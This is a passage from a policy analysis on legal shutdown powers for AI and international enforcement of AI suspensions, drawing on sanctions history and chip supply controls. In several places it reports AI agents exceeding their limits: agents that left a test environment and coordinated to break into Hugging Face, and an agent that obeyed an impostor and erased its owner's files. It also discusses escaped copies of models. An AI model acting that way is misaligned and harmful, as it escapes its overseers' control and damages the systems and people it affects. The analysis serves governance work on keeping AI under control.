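The main federal proposal to fill this gap is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The order would apply while the company contested it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if it went unanswered for five days. The company would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

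The bill has several gaps. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that an incident, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control, "has occurred". The bill would also initially cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, so it might miss the mid-sized firm in the Brown example. It also excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that this covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, even though the agents had left the controlled environment.

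The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill among the recent proposals.

California has moved further but also has no shutdown power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026 he ordered officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea, but the order did not require any company to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

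The resulting recommendations came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could act before harm occurred, but would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

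The power is meant for companies that refuse to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such refusals are plausible. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a company has little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is easy, because shutting down costs it money and helps its competitors. The recommendations need legislation, which California's lawmakers can introduce from 7 December 2026.

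The state also wants developers to report incidents sooner. Its current rules, summarised in an analysis by the California State Assembly, give a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The November recommendations would cut the 15 days to 48 hours, which would have helped in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where finding the source took days, but would not help much against someone copying weights in 13 minutes.

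Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism applies only partly to the House bill, which requires companies to maintain a working shutdown capability and officials to verify compliance afterwards. But that capability applies to the company's own technology and would do little about copies on machines the company does not control.

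### The harm a fast shutdown can do

Officials who act within hours will often have some of the facts wrong. OpenAI first attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a single system that had gone astray while pursuing a test objective. Five weeks later, investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that 700 had joined the attack. Early accounts can also overstate a problem. When Anthropic contested the June order, it argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The government had disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders judge whether the order was justified.

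A system that is easy to stop can also be stopped by the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had only adopted its owner's display name. The agent erased its files, gave the stranger administrator rights and shut down. Impostors would similarly pose as an international body that could halt AI systems within minutes, so operators would need a quick way to check that an order was genuine.

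Even a justified shutdown can hurt people who depend on the system. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records, losing it without warning may cause little more than delay. If the model helps staff decide which patients to treat first, or checks prescriptions, the loss could be dangerous, especially if the hospital no longer has enough people who can do the work without it. The broadest measures would do the most damage. Vermeer concludes that they would severely disrupt essential services and probably still not fully contain a rogue AI, because the internet is global and has many alternative routes.

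The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives some idea of what a sudden stop can do. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Cancelling a shutdown order might likewise not restore every dependent service immediately.

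Other industries have learned to shut down in stages. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in a set order. The House bill would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and lesser measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving a hospital to last year's model takes some preparation, but it could keep a suspension from causing more than inconvenience.

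### Short holds followed by review

One compromise is to stop the system first, briefly and in a way officials can undo, and examine the evidence during the stop. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the stop does compared with the danger of waiting.

Suppose an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of false alarms, and a review takes five days. A dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of escaping each day it runs, and an escape would cause a loss of 100. Waiting for the review then has an expected loss of about 6. An immediate hold prevents that loss but causes a needless loss of 1 a day if the model is safe. Its expected loss is about 4.6, so the hold is better. If hospitals rely on the model and the daily loss is 2, the expected loss from the hold rises to about 9.1 and waiting is better. The hold would be better again if a backup halved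 the harm to hospitals, or if an escape caused a loss of 200 instead of 100.

A hold on training is easier to justify than a hold on a model in use. A developer can stop the run and continue from the last saved copy two weeks later. The developer loses time and pays for idle chips, but no patients or other users depend on the model yet. A treaty could therefore order training to stop at once, while giving essential users of an existing model a few hours to switch to an alternative. The exception would have to be narrow, because a dangerous AI agent could do a lot of harm in those hours, and any company might claim that its customers were essential.

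A hold is reversible only if the company keeps what it needs to restart. The House bill would require it to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which reviewers could also examine. The return of Fable and Mythos is a useful precedent, since Anthropic fixed a particular fault and restored access in steps over 19 days. Perez thinks current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured reopening.

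The review also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody decides by then. Under the House bill, the order would stay in force if the Secretary ignored a company's petition, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. A delayed review would therefore not release a dangerous model, but it could turn an emergency hold into an indefinite ban that nobody has to justify. If holds lapsed automatically instead, a government that wanted the system back could stall the review.

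An international agreement could set different defaults for models in use and models in training. A hold on a model in use might lapse after 14 days unless reviewers confirmed it, because much of the harm from a mistaken hold would fall on the public. A hold on training might continue until reviewers lifted it. The United States and China would probably object to the second rule, since either could keep the other's training run on hold by preventing reviewers from reaching a decision.

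## Universal membership and the effect of states that stay out

Even an order that takes effect within minutes has no force in a country that never joined the agreement. The effect of a country staying out depends on what it can supply. A country with no data centres or chip industry could ignore an AI suspension without affecting the outcome, but a country willing to host the suspended model could undo the suspension.

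### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1979

On 11 November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Whites were about 5 per cent of the population. Within days the UN Security Council asked all states to break off trade with Rhodesia and stop supplying it with oil. In January 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, said sanctions might end the rebellion in "weeks rather than months".

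The Security Council's first measures against Rhodesia were voluntary. In December 1966 it imposed the first mandatory economic sanctions in its history, but only on some goods. UN members had to stop buying Rhodesia's main exports, such as tobacco, chrome, copper and asbestos, and stop selling it oil, arms and vehicles. In May 1968 the Council extended the ban to almost all trade. Rhodesia therefore had two and a half years to find new buyers and build factories for goods it used to import.

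Rhodesia also had help from two neighbours. It had no coast, but its railways to South Africa and to the ports of Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony, stayed open. A British naval patrol kept oil tankers out of the Mozambican port of Beira, but oil arrived through another port and overland from South Africa. An official British inquiry led by the lawyer Thomas Bingham reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had been among the suppliers. For several years they had let the French company Total deliver the oil to Rhodesia while they replaced Total's supplies in South Africa.

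Rhodesian exports left by the same routes, often with papers that gave South Africa or Mozambique as the country of origin. UN officials looked for this trade by comparing statistics. If importers reported buying more South African chrome than South Africa reported selling, some of it had probably come from Rhodesia.

South Africa and Portugal were both members of the UN, so the mandatory sanctions against Rhodesia bound them, but they refused to comply. South Africa feared that success would encourage sanctions against its own system of white rule, and Portugal was fighting to keep its African colonies. Universal membership would not have closed this gap in the sanctions, because the states whose compliance mattered most were already members.

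The United States then opened a smaller gap in 1971, when Congress passed the Byrd Amendment. The law stopped the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while allowing them from communist ones. In practice this exempted Rhodesian chrome, because American steelmakers were buying chrome from the Soviet Union. Congress ended the exemption in 1977.

Rhodesia's exports fell by about a third in the first year, but its economy grew strongly from the late 1960s until 1974. Its position worsened after Mozambique became independent in 1975 and closed the border in March 1976. South Africa, which wanted better relations with the rest of Africa, also began pressing Rhodesia's leaders to accept majority rule. They agreed to a settlement in December 1979. The timing suggests that two neighbours mattered more than the hundred or so distant states that had been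 enforcing sanctions for years. But independent Mozambique also gave guerrillas a base for attacks on Rhodesia, so the war intensified as the trade routes closed, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Other governments could have put pressure on the neighbours, but in 1973 Britain and the United States vetoed a draft resolution that would have limited purchases of certain goods from South Africa and the Portuguese territories. Britain had large investments in South Africa and did not want a trade war there.

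### Who breaks sanctions and why

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early examined American sanctions since 1950 and found that two kinds of outside help made the sanctions more likely to fail. Some states trade with the target for profit, since the sellers that remain can charge more when others leave. A much smaller number give the target aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba.

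The profitable trade often ran through allies of the United States. Early's examples include Dubai, whose merchants supplied Iran while the United Arab Emirates hosted American forces. An ally's companies can expect fairly mild treatment, because Washington needs their government's cooperation on other matters. The trade may be partly a result of the sanctions' failure rather than its cause, since sanctions that drag on give outsiders more time to build up trade. But the profit motive would also apply to an AI suspension, since hosting a model becomes more profitable as other countries shut it down.

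The trade in AI chips already shows a similar pattern. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. UN officials compared trade records in much the same way for Rhodesian chrome.

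### How the Montreal Protocol drew in outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have taken over the production that members gave up.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. Members later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could keep trading if it showed that it was obeying the limits anyway, so countries were not penalized simply for failing to sign.

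Suppose a country gains 9 by staying free to make CFCs, and its trade in the restricted goods with each of ten equal markets is worth 2. If four of the markets have joined the treaty, the country loses 8 by staying out, less than the 9 it gains, so it does not join. Once a fifth market joins, the country would lose 10, so it does better to join too. Its joining then puts more pressure on the countries still outside. The Montreal Protocol ensured a large initial group because it could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

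Members also had a selfish reason to apply the trade restrictions, which protected their own manufacturers from competitors who ignored the limits. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the treaty's wide membership to these restrictions.

The Montreal Protocol offered other inducements besides its trade limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay their added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Joining also became cheaper as substitutes became available for many uses. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and joined in 1992, probably had more reason to fear the trade limits. Every UN member had ratified the Protocol by September 2009, 22 years after its adoption.

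Universal membership of the Montreal Protocol did not end violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later traced around half of the increase to eastern China, though China had been a party for more than two decades. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Monitoring stations can detect CFCs in the air thousands of kilometres from the factory, but they cannot detect a secret training run.

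### How the Financial Action Task Force reaches non-members

The Financial Action Task Force has only about 40 members and no treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards on money laundering and terrorist financing, mostly through regional bodies. Its main sanction is to place a jurisdiction on one of two public lists. The "grey list" names jurisdictions with weaknesses they have agreed to fix, and the "black list" names those it considers most dangerous.

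The lists work mainly through banks. A bank in a small country usually needs an account at a larger bank in New York or London to make payments in dollars or pounds. When the country is listed, the larger bank has to check those payments more carefully, and its own regulator may fine it if it misses something. The larger bank may raise its charges or close the account. Companies in the listed country then find it harder to trade and borrow, and they press their government to change the law.

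The group listed 23 jurisdictions as non-cooperative in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 it had taken them all off the list after they changed their rules. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing sooner than others. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a grey listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national output.

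Countries find it easier to change their laws than to enforce them. The group's own review in 2022 found that 76 per cent of jurisdictions had satisfactory rules, but that many still struggled to enforce them effectively. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the black list for well over a decade, partly because they were already cut off from much of the banking system and had less to lose. The group is also lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, one of its basic standards, but did not list it. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without putting Russia on either list.

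### When control of a market can replace membership

| Regime | What outsiders or the target needed | Who controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Rhodesia | Routes to the sea | South Africa and Portugal, which refused to take part | Trade continued for a decade |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs, and markets for goods containing them | Mostly industrial countries that had joined | Universal membership in 22 years |
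| Financial Action Task Force | Payments in dollars and other major currencies | Banks in member countries | Most outsiders changed their laws, but enforcement is uneven |

The Financial Action Task Force comes closest to making universal membership unnecessary, because non-member countries change their laws to meet its standards. Members of the Montreal Protocol used access to their markets to bring other states in, but they still needed those states to join, since CFCs made anywhere damage the same ozone layer. The sanctions on Rhodesia show the danger when the states that refuse to take part control an essential trade route.

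Market pressure works best on an outside state that values access more than the forbidden activity and cannot easily find another supplier. It is weak against a state that already does without the market, which may increasingly describe China in the case of AI. It is nearly useless against the state that controls the market, which for AI is the United States.

### Stopping copies and limiting chips

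Nearly every country that hosts modern chips would have to take part to prevent every copy of a model from running. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example would fit in the memory of about 13 Nvidia H100 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If the same share applies to the whole stock, those countries have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, enough to hold more than 200,000 copies. This estimate is rough, but the conclusion would be the same if it were ten times too high.

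A suspension could require fewer governments than there are host countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. All five are American, so the US government could order them to stop running a model in their data centres abroad. The other 29 per cent would be more than enough to run a few copies.

Whether a few running copies of a model matter depends on why the model is dangerous. One copy is enough if the model can explain how to make a pathogen. But if the danger comes from a million copies working together, running them takes a great many chips. A suspension could then still work with some copies running in states that stayed out, as long as none of those states had enough chips to run that many.

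New chips come from a very short list of suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the main bottlenecks:

- One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.
- One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips.
- Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make most of the high-speed memory the chips need.

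Demand is concentrated as well. Epoch AI found that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-speed memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging (by value) in 2025. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore together stop most of the supply. For a country with no chip industry, this would be stronger pressure than the Montreal Protocol's trade limits.

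### What chip control can do about China

Estimates of China's share of compute differ because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large systems by location and warned that location does not determine who can use them, since customers can rent capacity on many of them online. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counted what Chinese companies own and left out smuggled chips.

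| What was counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

China's own chip designer, Huawei, depends on a separate and much weaker chain of manufacturers. Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is the main constraint. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

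A small share of chip output can still be enough for a forbidden training run. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would equip at least eight clusters of the larger size, though their real performance would probably be lower because Huawei's software is less mature. One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would equip two. Cutting off chips could keep China well behind the United States, which is the purpose of the current American controls, but could not by itself make China observe a suspension. China would have to agree, or other states would have to coerce it in some other way.

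Chips already installed are another limit. Leading companies had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Chips normally lose their importance fairly quickly because newer ones keep raising the standard. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. If a suspension froze the frontier, the old chips would be good enough to reach it for as long as they worked.

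Smuggling adds to China's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that American rules generally allowed until recently.

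The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule in November to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Thailand is a US treaty ally, which fits Early's finding that evasion tends to happen in allied countries.

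The rule resembles the methods of the Financial Action Task Force. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns their customers, as banks do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports from them. The threshold of about 750 H100s per data centre or linked group of data centres is fairly high for safety purposes. By the earlier figures for a 16-chip cluster, 750 chips would take about 16 days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

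Other countries may also be less willing to help with a rule that protects an American lead than with one that restrains everybody. Martin found that a state leading a sanctions coalition is more persuasive when it visibly gives something up, and the same applies here. A supplier can also lose its control by using it too freely. President Trump defended selling older chips to China by saying that otherwise "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was already ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it built up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind.

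### Britain's case against acting alone

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, proposed giving the British government a legal power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model in an emergency. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), it argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. It preferred to strengthen cyber defences and said it was considering more targeted measures.

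Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported a similar view from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks a shutdown switch in one country would not protect it from systems built in another. A British switch would indeed not stop a superintelligence in an American data centre. But this is a weaker reason for Britain to refuse the power altogether, because some dangerous systems may be running in British data centres, where no foreign government could shut them down as quickly as the British government could. Clement-Jones said the government lacked clear authority to order such a shutdown.

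Nearly every country could also make the government's argument. If each declines to prepare because it cannot solve the problem alone, no country will be able to carry out an international suspension. A domestic power would do little against foreign models today, but Britain would need it to keep any promise to other states.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members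 to explore creating a new institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Crossing one would lead to a meeting, not an automatic suspension. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch. The United States and China have received about 82 per cent of AI compute since 2022, so the countries that signed can have received at most about 18 per cent. Britain's absence is somewhat at odds with its government's view that acting alone is useless, which gives it more reason than most to support joint action.

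The American government opposes international control of AI on principle. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for stronger oversight but said France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models.

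The next day France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China has been proposing a World AI Cooperation Organisation since 2025. China risks little by supporting an international body while the United States is certain to oppose it, so its support is weak evidence that it would stop its own developers.

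The United States and China have made more progress with each other. At a summit in Washington that ended on 26 September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. But Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If both sides obeyed a suspension, it would preserve that lead while it was in force, so Trump's objection makes more sense if the United States expects China to cheat.

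The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites this argument from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, and an investor's objection that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Public statements did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has promised to stop a system because the other raised an alarm.

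Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this commitment. The separate AI dialogue planned for November does not appear to have met by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

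US and Chinese military officials did meet on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication in general. China suspended the two countries' existing hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel that either side can close during a dispute might be unavailable when an incident is most likely to look like an attack.

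## A shared enforcement force

If a government will not shut down a suspended AI system on its territory, other governments may need to send their own people there. They could create a standing force that a common body recruits, pays and commands, and can deploy without asking each member first. They could lend national troops, ships or officials for a particular mission and keep the right to withdraw them. Or they could send unarmed inspectors, who can count chips and test models but have to leave if the host government orders them out.

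Governments have accepted standing bodies of unarmed inspectors, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent by governments, and in early 1999 news reports revealed that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly. Inspectors of AI data centres would face similar suspicions of spying, because they would work close to model weights and trade secrets.

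### Article 43 and the forces that never existed

The founders of the United Nations planned for members to commit armed forces to it in advance. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, every member promises to make forces, assistance and rights of passage available to the Security Council "on its call". But the promise depends on special agreements, which the Council must negotiate and each state must ratify. These would set the number and type of troops, how ready they must be and where they are kept. Article 45 also requires members to keep air force units available for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members, was supposed to help the Council plan operations and direct the forces.

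In February 1946 the Council asked the committee to work out the details. By April 1947 its members had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles (Levin 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*). They disagreed mainly about what each permanent member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted equal numbers of land, sea and air forces from each, and feared that any other rule would favour the West. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country could send mostly ships and another mostly soldiers. Under the Soviet rule, the permanent member with the smallest navy would have limited how many ships the others could provide.

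The two sides also disagreed about where the forces should go after a mission. The Soviet text, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 43*, would have sent them home within 30 to 90 days. The other four governments wanted the special agreements to settle where the forces would be stationed, which could have left troops at bases abroad. The Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947. Johnstone notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating agreements that would each have put tens of thousands of troops on call.

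The Cold War is the usual explanation for this failure, but governments may also have been unwilling to give up control of their own soldiers. Events in the 1990s support the second explanation, since Russia and at least five other states favoured carrying out Article 43 but the United States and Britain did not publicly support it. During the Gulf War, the United States had also opposed putting the coalition's forces under the Military Staff Committee.

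The Council has instead authorised coalitions of volunteers in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. The committee still meets (33 times in 2023) but has never helped command any forces. Levin argues that Article 43 probably remains legally valid, and that no permanent member could veto a decision to start negotiating, because that decision is procedural. States would still have to ratify the agreements, and a permanent member could veto any decision to use the troops. Article 43 would have made forces easier to assemble without making the Council more willing to send them.

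### Naval patrols against Rhodesia and Iraq

Without Article 43 forces, states enforced several UN embargoes with their own ships. The figures in this table come from *The Beira Patrol* (Mobley, 2002), *Operation Sharp Guard* (Reddy, 1997), and the Pentagon's official history of the Gulf War.

| Patrol | Who took part | Ships checked | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beira, Mozambique, 1966–75 | Britain | 47 tankers intercepted in the first five years | Oil arriving through another port and from South Africa |
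| Waters around Iraq, first seven months | More than a dozen navies | Over 7,500 challenged, 964 boarded, 51 diverted | Trade by land, mostly in later years |
| Adriatic, 1992–96 | 14 countries | About 74,000 challenged, 6,000 inspected at sea, over 1,400 sent to port | Smuggling by land |

Britain began the Beira patrol in March 1966 to keep oil from Rhodesia, but the navy could not turn a ship back without permission from the country where it was registered. In April Greece refused permission, and a Greek tanker, the *Joanna V*, sailed into port with a British frigate escorting it. Four days later the Security Council authorised Britain alone to use force to stop tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia, so the navy no longer needed that permission.

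The navy intercepted 47 tankers and let 42 continue. The other five either ignored the navy or left under escort. A minister told Parliament in 1971 that no oil for Rhodesia had passed through Beira, according to *Beira Patrol* in Hansard, the official record of debates. This was true, but it mattered little because by September 1966 Rhodesia was getting about 220,000 gallons of oil a day by other routes and needed only 200,000 under rationing. The port of Lourenço Marques gained the traffic (Hansard, 1971).

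The navy estimated that closing every port in Mozambique and South Africa would have taken seven aircraft carriers and at least 60 frigates. Britain considered asking other countries for help, but officials feared that this would lead to a wider UN debate about sanctions and a Soviet offer of help that would be hard to refuse. Britain also could not easily end the patrol, because that would have looked like giving up on sanctions. A total of 76 British warships took part, and one estimate put the cost at £100 million.

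When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council did not repeat this restriction. It called on all states that were cooperating with Kuwait and had warships in the area to halt and inspect shipping. Each government kept command of its own ships, and the patrols continued until 2003. They were more useful than the Beira patrol because they covered Iraq's access to the sea instead of a single foreign port, but they could not stop trade by lorry or pipeline. American-led investigators later estimated that Iraq had earned about $8 billion through trade agreements outside UN control, mainly with Jordan, Syria and Turkey. The United States tolerated much of the Jordanian and Turkish trade because both governments were its partners.

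### Customs officers and warships around Yugoslavia

The sanctions on Yugoslavia were the most thorough attempt to monitor land and water routes together. As the country broke apart in 1991, the Security Council banned arms sales to all of it. In May 1992 the Council also banned most trade with Serbia and Montenegro, the two republics that still formed a Yugoslav state. Their goods could move by road and rail through several neighbours, along the Danube, or through Montenegro's Adriatic ports.

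European governments and the United States lent customs officers to Yugoslavia's neighbours. According to a summary on the legal database vLex, these "sanctions assistance missions" worked in six countries and had a communications centre at the European Commission in Brussels. The visiting officers advised local customs services, which kept the power to stop a shipment. If a lorry driver's papers gave a destination beyond Serbia, for example, the officers could ask the Brussels centre to check whether the papers were genuine. From 1993 the Western European Union, a European defence organisation, also sent police and customs officers to help Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania on the Danube, according to CVCE's *WEU operations on the Danube (1993–1996)*.

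NATO and the Western European Union began separate naval patrols in July 1992. At first they could only monitor ships, but that November they gained the power to stop them. Willem van Eekelen, then the Western European Union's secretary-general, later called it strange and "even dangerous" to have two similar operations with different rules in the same waters, according to Bruxelles2 (2011). In June 1993 the two organisations merged their patrols under NATO command as Operation Sharp Guard. They divided the Strait of Otranto, the entrance to the Adriatic, into boxes and made one warship responsible for each.

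The patrols caught only six ships trying to break the sanctions, and reportedly none got through. *Termination Of Operation Sharp Guard* gives totals from November 1992, seven months before the merger, so they don't show how much the joint command improved enforcement. The small number of attempts suggests that the patrols deterred smugglers, but smugglers may simply have moved to the roads. Reddy suspects that the slow start gave Yugoslav firms time to find such routes. Macedonia was a weak point because much of its trade depended on Serbia, and smugglers also brought in fuel from Albania.

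The sanctions and the government's reckless printing of money seriously damaged Serbia's economy. In August 1994 Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, who wanted the sanctions lifted, announced a blockade of the Bosnian Serbs he had been supporting. He agreed to a peace settlement in November 1995. In a statement quoted by the United Nations (1996), the Security Council credited the neighbouring states, the customs missions and the patrols with a very important contribution to the settlement. But NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces that autumn, and Croatian and Bosnian troops had taken territory from them. Reddy concludes that nobody can isolate the effect of the sanctions. The sanctions had also been in place for more than three years before the settlement, and tens of thousands of people died in that time.

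Even so, the customs missions are probably the best model for shared enforcement of an AI suspension. Many countries will have data centres but few officials who can tell a forbidden training run from ordinary business. Visiting engineers could help these governments check chip imports and cloud companies' customers, without taking over the governments' powers. After the Security Council suspended sanctions on Yugoslavia, the missions there kept the means of reimposing them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Yugoslavia Meets with EU/OSCE Sanctions Coordinator* (1996). AI inspectors could likewise stay on after a suspension ended. But the host government would have to want the help, or at least accept it.

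### Monitoring North Korea after the Russian veto

A single vote can end the work of unarmed monitors. From 2009 a panel of experts investigated violations of the UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, although thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it and China abstained. Russia was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine at the time. Just before the panel closed at the end of April, UN monitors reported that debris in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

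In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, found that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds during 2024, as well as more than 11,000 troops. The second, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

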